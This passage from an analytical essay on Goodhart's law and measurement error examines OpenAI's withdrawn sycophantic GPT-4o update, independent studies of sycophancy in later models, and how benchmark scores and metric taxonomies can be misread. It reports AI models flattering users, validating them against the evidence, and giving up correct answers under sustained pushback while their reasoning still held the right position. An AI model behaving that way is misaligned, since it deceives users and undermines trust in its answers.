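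The review was the more important failure in this launch. A better review could have stopped a flattering update whatever caused the flattery, while changing the reward would have removed only one cause. Over a series of updates, OpenAI would need to fix both, because a test that keeps rejecting what the training produces puts constant pressure on the people who run it.

### What OpenAI said it would change

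OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

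In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Doing so may not remove the bias, because the people in Cheng's experiments wanted to return to the model that flattered them. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

OpenAI has since started to measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

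OpenAI produced these figures itself, and it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the scores used in training and testing define sycophancy in similar ways, both will miss the same kinds of flattery, as the thumbs ratings and A/B tests did. In October 2025 OpenAI added new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

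That same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily active users had counted in favour of the April update and were still a target, although OpenAI could now weigh them against a sycophancy test.

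### Sycophancy in later models

Independent researchers Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o but still sycophantic. They tested both in 20-turn conversations in the ChatGPT interface, with another AI model playing users who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by the strength of each instance. Sycophancy alone averaged 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also rarely pushed back against the user.

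Kirgis and colleagues also tested the models through the API, which software developers use and most researchers test. GPT-4o was more sycophantic there than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 was about the same in both. When they retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A sycophancy score can therefore go out of date without any announcement from the company.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two routes for newer models from four companies. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one set of 1,000 posts, readers had judged the writer at fault, and the researchers checked whether the model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account. For another 1,000 conflicts, they gave the model each side's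 version separately and counted the model as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault. The table combines the four measures.

| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer interface | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

ChatGPT had the highest rate in the interface that ordinary people use. An evaluation run only through the API would have understated it by 18 percentage points, a gap in coverage like the one OpenAI had in April 2025. The rates don't measure how many replies were harmful, though. Klem and Peters acknowledge that validation and gentle criticism can be appropriate, and that a Reddit forum's verdicts are not moral truth. An earlier version of GPT-4o also scored three of the four measures.

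Models can also give in during longer conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct position when a mistaken user, played by an AI model, kept arguing. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 25% after five turns and on 65% after 25. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42% to 74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51% to 97%. These totals include the 2% to 6% of questions on which the models were wrong from the start. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the final figures show how models behave under pressure rather than how often people receive false agreement.

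Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies in which the model gave in to pressure. A test of factual knowledge would miss this failure, because the model could have answered correctly without the pressure.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Klem and Peters cite a comparison in which Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with users' factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test of how much models protect users' self-image. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers rarely ask people whether they find the replies sycophantic. A developer that uses a single sycophancy score as its launch test could approve a model that flatters people in ways the score doesn't measure.

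None of these studies included the version that OpenAI withdrew, so they cannot show how much better the 2026 models are. OpenAI now has a test for sycophancy, which it previously lacked, but outside researchers still find frequent sycophancy in its models, especially in long conversations and in the consumer version of ChatGPT.

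## Whether Goodhart taxonomies leave out the measurer

Training GPT-4o on user ratings was a standard case of Goodhart's law. The mistake in OpenAI's launch review is harder to classify, because the managers would have made it whatever had caused the model's flattery. Theorists have described in detail how Goodhart's law operates, but their classifications may not cover a mistake like this one.

### The four variants

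*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets out four variants of the law, and several later accounts start from these. It defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper centres on a "regulator" who cannot observe the goal, G, and so acts on a measure, M. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a cut-off and accepts only options that score at least that much. Such a regulator is a measurer, and only the adversarial variant involves anyone else.

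Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error that follows a bell curve. An option with a very high score probably has both a high G and a lucky error, so people who pick the highest scorers should expect them to be worse than they look. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

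Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones. The measurer may have fitted too simple a rule to a limited range of cases. A running coach might notice that runners improve with every extra mile up to 60 a week, then recruit people who run 150, many of whom are injured. The relationship itself may also change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that give readings that are too low in winds above their design limit.

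In causal Goodhart, the measurer changes the world in a way that breaks the link between the metric M and the goal G. Someone might use a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. A cruder example is a teacher who alters the marks, which raises M without changing G.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals act on what they know about what the measurer rewards. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

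### Errors that the variants already contain

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law involves a mistake by the person reading the measure. Suppose a ministry introduces a school test with an average score of 70, and only 70% of a school's distance from that average reflects its teaching, while the rest is luck. A school that scores 90 then deserves, on average, 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 84. A parent who takes the 90 at face value overrates the school by an average of six points.

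That calculation does not depend on selection, and the parent would be just as wrong after looking up one school out of curiosity. Manheim and Garrabrant still say that this variant requires selection, presumably because a school scoring 50 deserves 56, so the errors cancel out across all schools. Only someone who concentrates on the top scorers will be disappointed repeatedly.

Demski and Garrabrant think regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because the measurer can "just use Bayes". In this example, that means moving each score towards the average to allow for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say the effect cannot be avoided. Both can be right, because the gap between 90 and 84 remains even if a parent rightly expects 84.

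The adjustment can also change which school looks best. Luck affects small schools' scores more, so perhaps only 40% of their distance from the average is real, compared with 80% for large schools. A small school that scores 90 would then be adjusted to 78, and a large school that scores 88 to about 84.

Causal Goodhart is less clearly a mistake. A builder who knows exactly how windmills slow the wind may still put up too many, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the effect requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding. They add that in practice it can come from a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or from a lack of foresight.

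How they classify a false belief depends on what the measurer does with it. BP's executives seem to have believed that a refinery with few injuries was also unlikely to explode. There are at least three things a company could do with that belief:

- It could promote the managers of the sites with the lowest injury rates. That is selection, and it produces regressional Goodhart, made worse because most injuries have causes unrelated to explosions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake an "ignored additional cause".
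- It could run a campaign about gloves and handrails to bring the rate down. That is an intervention, so any resulting failure is causal.
- Its executives could read the low rate and leave the refinery alone. No variant covers this, although the belief is just as false.

BP's vice-president described the third when he explained why executives had not intervened further at Texas City.

### Optimisation in the formal models

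Mathematical work on Goodhart's law also starts with someone pushing a measure upwards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model of a goal plus an error to examine when a very high score stops indicating a good option. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is weak, meaning that higher scores overstate the goal but still indicate better options. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the law can become strong, meaning that among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G.

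Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the measure's errors usually have the same spread. But in one case out of 100, there is a serious mistake, such as a slip in data entry, and the error is drawn from a bell curve ten times as wide.

| Score | Average true value if all errors are ordinary | Average true value if 1% of cases have gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
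| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

With ordinary errors alone, a score of 6 would be extremely rare, so nearly all 6s come from gross errors. Someone who always chooses the highest score will end up with options close to average.

Nobody in this example games the measure, and the table would mislead a casual reader of one score as easily as someone choosing among thousands, so the mathematics could describe misreading. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang present it as a way to understand the risk of optimising an approximate measure, and they warn about algorithms that act on complex environments and change them. Their basic equation also has a single, fixed relationship between M and G, so it cannot represent a measure like the Dutch clear-up rate, whose meaning changed over the years as crime changed.

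Other work on Goodhart's law also starts from selection on a proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) offers a version that, as its subtitle indicates, does not assume independence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how true quality changes as a system selects more strongly for a learned proxy. It illustrates the causal variant with the length of answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting on it then produces longer answers that are no better. Overoptimisation begins only when someone selects on the proxy, but a person reading its scores could mistake length for quality before then.

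### Regulators, agents and proxies

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) tried to unite Goodhart's law with similar ideas from economics, biology and neuroscience under the name "proxy failure". In their account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials offered a reward for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some people began breeding rats.

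John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal. In Hanoi, killing rats raised the proxy and served the goal, but breeding them only raised the proxy. Agents need not intend this, because trial and error will eventually lead an algorithm, or evolution, to such behaviour.

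The theory accounts for the measurer more than the two conditions suggest. John and colleagues explain that regulators need proxies because they can seldom observe the goal directly, cannot foresee every future situation, and have to rank options. They also note that even random change in a complex environment tends to separate a proxy from its goal, so drift can occur without gaming. They suggest that uninformative proxies survive because better information may take too many resources to obtain, or because a regulator may face no penalty for using a poor measure.

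That last reason fits several of the measurers here. John and colleagues expect a company whose departments use bad proxies to go bankrupt eventually, which gives its managers a reason to fix the proxies. The British payers did not face bankruptcy when their thresholds stayed too low. BP faced market pressure, but explosions are so rare that an executive could rely on the wrong number for years before it cost the company anything.

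In an appendix, John and colleagues regroup the four variants into problems of inference (regressional and extremal), in which someone draws a wrong conclusion from fixed data, and problems of control (causal and adversarial), in which someone changes the world. They call inference problems "of minor interest here" unless they lead to action in the world, as when a robot carries out a plan based on a bad estimate.

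This undervalues decisions to do nothing. A regulator who wrongly concludes that a refinery is safe does not send inspectors, and a board that sees green ratings does not ask about a department in decline. They do not act on their inference as the robot does, but the inference still determines what happens. This harm is hard to explain with a theory built around feedback to agents, because it comes from feedback the regulator never gave.

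In *Proxy failures in practice*, a commentary published with the article, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection. They accept the theory but argue that many proxies fail without any feedback loop. Scientific publishers, for example, make profit margins of 20% to 40%, but those profits owe much to indirect public subsidies, copyright, and researchers who write and review papers without the publisher paying them. Profit would therefore be a misleading measure of a publisher's performance even if the firm had never changed its behaviour to raise its margin. They also discuss universities that count public appearances as evidence of their benefit to society, and note that eugenicists had huge audiences in the 1920s. The commentary shows that such cases exist but does not try to estimate how common they are.

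### Splitting a wrong reading into three parts

When a score misleads, the total error can be split into three parts: misreading at the time of design, drift in the world since then, and the measured party's response. The split is a bookkeeping device rather than an established formula. It uses four numbers:

1. the score as the reader takes it;
2. what that score meant, on average, when the measurer designed the test;
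3. what it would mean today if nobody had reacted to the test;
4. what it actually means today.

The imaginary school test gives the first two numbers, 90 and 84. Suppose that the subject has since changed while the questions have not, so that a school scoring 90 would now deserve 78 even if no teacher had paid attention to the test. In fact teachers have drilled their pupils in the test's question types, and a school that scores 90 deserves only 70. Then

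90 − 70 = (90 − 84) + (84 − 78) + (78 − 70)

20 = 6 + 6 + 8

The parts always add up to the total, because each middle number is added once and subtracted once. The first two parts, which total 12 points, pass the fixed-behaviour test. If the ministry stopped every trick, the school's score would still be 12 points too high.

The parts can have opposite signs. SWE-bench Verified supplies an example, if we again assume that only a model that has seen the answers can pass its 82 faulty problems. A score of 80.8% would then mean that an unexposed model had solved 96.7% of the sound problems, but a model that owed 31 of its passes to memory had solved only 89.2% of them. Leaving drift at zero,

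80.8 − 89.2 = (80.8 − 96.7) + (96.7 − 89.2)

−8.4 = −15.9 + 7.5

The faulty tests understate the model's ability, and the memorised answers offset part of that error. Without the 31 memorised answers, the model would score 74.6%, which is 14.6 points below its ability instead of 8.4. Stopping the gaming would make the benchmark fairer between developers but less accurate about this model.

The third number in the list is the hardest to find, because it is what the measurement would have been if nobody had reacted. Measurers can sometimes approximate it by finding a group with no reason to react. Richardson's study of influenza vaccination did something like this by comparing heart patients with other patients whose payment threshold had not changed. An AI developer can compare a model's results on public problems with its results on new private ones of similar difficulty, though whether the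 difficulty is similar is a matter of judgement.

The parts are not fully separate. If an outdated test is also easier to drill for, drift has increased the damage from drilling, but the formula counts that extra damage as response. Accidental training exposure is also hard to classify. It affects the score in the same way as cheating, but it belongs under design or drift because it is not a response to the benchmark.

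Complacency does not fit into this sum because it is an error of action. A payer may know that 80% of patients receive a treatment and that 90% is achievable, yet not ask for more because practices have met the 70% target. The reading error is zero, but patients still miss out. When complacency starts from a misreading, as with surgeons who take an average survival rate as proof that all is well, the formula covers the misreading but not the decision to stop trying to improve.

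A large reading error may also do no harm. If a ministry closes schools that deserve less than 60, it will keep the imaginary school open whether it believes the school deserves 90 or 70. If the limit is 75, mistaking a 70 for a 90 keeps a failing school open. To know how much an indicator's error matters, the measurer has to know which decisions depend on the indicator.

### The six cases compared

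For each case, the table gives the closest of the four variants, even when the match is poor. If a case involved more than one failure, the table lists them separately.

| Case | Who erred | Does the failure remain if behaviour stays fixed? | Nearest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital boards and chance | Boards, and the staff who designed their reports | Yes | Regressional |
| Texas City injury rate | BP's executives, and OSHA | Yes for the misreading; no for the managers' tunnel vision | Regressional, with an ignored additional cause |
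| Payment targets for GPs | The payers, who set thresholds too low and left them there | Yes for the overpayment; no for the slowdown, so far as it came from lost incentives | None for the payers; adversarial where practices excluded patients to raise their results |
| Dutch clear-up rate | Anyone who judged the police by it | Yes | Extremal, but without selection |
| SWE-bench Verified | The benchmark's makers, and developers who kept reporting it | Yes for faulty tests; no for deliberate training on the answers | Extremal for faulty tests; adversarial for deliberate training |
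| GPT-4o update | The managers who approved the launch | Yes for the review; no for training on ratings | Regressional for the review; causal for the training |

The hospital boards are the best match, because a board that picks out the worst month on a chart is selecting an extreme value of a noisy measure. The wind gauge is comparable to SWE-bench Verified, which was roughly accurate for weak models but scored models near its ceiling too low.

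The Dutch police case is a weaker match. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection pushing a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, but the Dutch police ended up in a new region because crime changed, not because they chased the rate.

The GP thresholds don't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, even though the model they start from includes a cut-off. In that model, a regulator accepts only options that score above the cut-off, which creates the pressure that leads to failure. A cut-off below every current score rejects nothing, so the model predicts no Goodhart effect. The British payers came close to this situation in the years when they left most thresholds unchanged. The problem was that the measure exerted too little pressure, whereas the taxonomy's variants all describe the effects of using a measure to select or change something.

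### Construct validity

Psychologists have long discussed readings that are wrong from the start in terms of construct validity. This concerns whether a test score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, such as intelligence or depression, which nobody can observe directly. Under American professional standards, a good argument for validity combines evidence and theory to support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A test is therefore never simply valid, and the standards advise researchers to check validity again in their own sample where possible.

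*Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024), another commentary on John and colleagues' article, describes what happens when researchers skip this. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has 36 items, which researchers in many countries add up into one score for social ability. This makes sense only if the items measure the same thing, and studies in several languages have found that the single-score model fits poorly. A recent meta-analysis looked at how well the items agreed with one another across samples, and half the estimates fell below the level researchers usually consider acceptable. Even so, researchers often compare total scores between populations and draw conclusions about which has more social ability.

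Those conclusions can be wrong even if the people taking the test do not game it. The researchers are the measurers, because they choose the test, add up the items and interpret the total.

Higgins and colleagues blame part of the problem on "proxy pruning", in which researchers keep the kinds of evidence that are easy to report and drop the rest. It is easier to report statistics on how well a test's items agree than to work out what the test is supposed to measure. In research on well-being, some researchers have preferred measures that correlate strongly with income, good government and freedom. They cannot say why a stronger correlation makes a better measure unless they first decide whether well-being means happiness, satisfaction with life or something else.

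The commentary also cites evidence that studies across psychology routinely accept measures without enough support for their validity. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) calls the decisions behind this "questionable measurement practices", meaning researchers' choices that raise doubts about a measure and therefore about a study's conclusions. The causes it lists include ignorance and negligence as well as misrepresentation, so the term covers honest mistakes.

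*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) raises the same concern about AI testing. It compares giving language models human intelligence and personality tests to measuring a robot's pulse. The device may return a number, but the number cannot mean what it would for a person, because a robot has no pulse. Similarly, a model may legitimately get a high score on a human exam and still lack the abilities that a person with that score would have.

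Construct validity directly addresses one part of the three-part sum, misreading at design. It also addresses drift if someone repeats the check as conditions change. It helps much less with complacency, because a payer can have a perfectly valid test and still not know when to ask for more.

### Whether the omission matters

The comparison table supports the view that the omission is a defect. Every case in it includes a failure that would have remained if nobody had reacted to the measure, and in several cases this was the main failure. A measurer who learned about bad indicators only from the four variants would watch for cheating, excessive selection and careless interventions, but nothing in the list would prompt them to check whether the number meant what people thought it did when they introduced it.

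When OpenAI chose a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, it checked for training exposure, a worry that Goodhart's law encourages, but reported no similar check for faulty tests. A gap in the taxonomy can lead to this kind of omission, but it did not cause this one, since OpenAI's engineers had just found faulty tests in the old benchmark.

There is a good argument for leaving the taxonomies as they are. Manheim and Garrabrant aim to explain the effects of optimisation, and they remark that Goodhart's law has already been extended so widely that its meaning may no longer be clear. Adding every kind of misread number would make that worse. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, summarise the variants as ways in which a proxy collapses once it becomes a target, and a classification can describe those failures well without covering proxies that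 nobody targets.

But the division of labour works only if somebody does the other half. Few of the hospital boards, oil executives and health officials in these cases are likely to have consulted the literature on construct validity, which grew up around psychological tests. Neither literature covers complacency. Goddard and Smith's list of nine consequences does, but it comes from public management and has no mathematics to connect it with the rest.

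A compromise is to stretch the existing variants to cover the measurer. A board's attention to its worst month can count as selection, and a change in crime can count as a change of regime. Higgins and colleagues extend the theory of proxy failure to a higher level by treating validity as the proxy. Researchers are then the agents and journals the regulators, and the researchers supply whatever evidence of validity is easiest to see. John and colleagues allow for this, because a regulator at one level can be an agent at the next, as BP's executives were in answering to shareholders.

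Stretching a taxonomy is worthwhile if it leads to the right remedy, and for errors caused by chance it does. A parent who adjusts a noisy score towards the average and a board that uses control limits are both correcting the error in the regressional variant, whether or not anyone calls their attention "selection".

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that typical options avoid extremal Goodhart and that trouble comes from optimising too hard, so the natural remedy is to optimise less. That remedy works badly for the clear-up rate. A Dutch minister who put less pressure on the police would still have been reading a rate whose meaning had changed, so the remedy was a different indicator.

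Stretching upwards may explain why a measurer was careless, since a researcher who needs to publish has little reason to question a popular test. But it does not identify the error in the reading. It also fails for measurers whom nobody rewards, such as a parent reading a league table.

The taxonomies seem sound as accounts of optimisation, but incomplete as checklists for people who run indicators because they leave out the measurer. It is fair to call this a defect only when someone uses them as checklists, which happens easily because "Goodhart's law" has become the common name for almost any problem with a number.

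Manheim moved from classification to design in *Building Less Flawed Metrics: Dodging Goodhart and Campbell's Laws* (2018). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, so both laws concern what happens after a measure comes into use. The work's listed subjects include perverse incentives and the cobra effect. A designer who wanted to cover the other two parts of the sum would also test what a score means before anyone relies on it, and repeat the test on a fixed schedule.

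John and colleagues end with similar advice. They quote the business writers Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, who tell managers to assume that a metric will drift over time unless a regular process validates it independently. A simple process would be to inspect a random sample of schools each year and compare the inspectors' judgements with the scores. In the school example, this would reveal the whole 20-point gap but not how much of it came from drilling, so the ministry would need further evidence before blaming the teachers.
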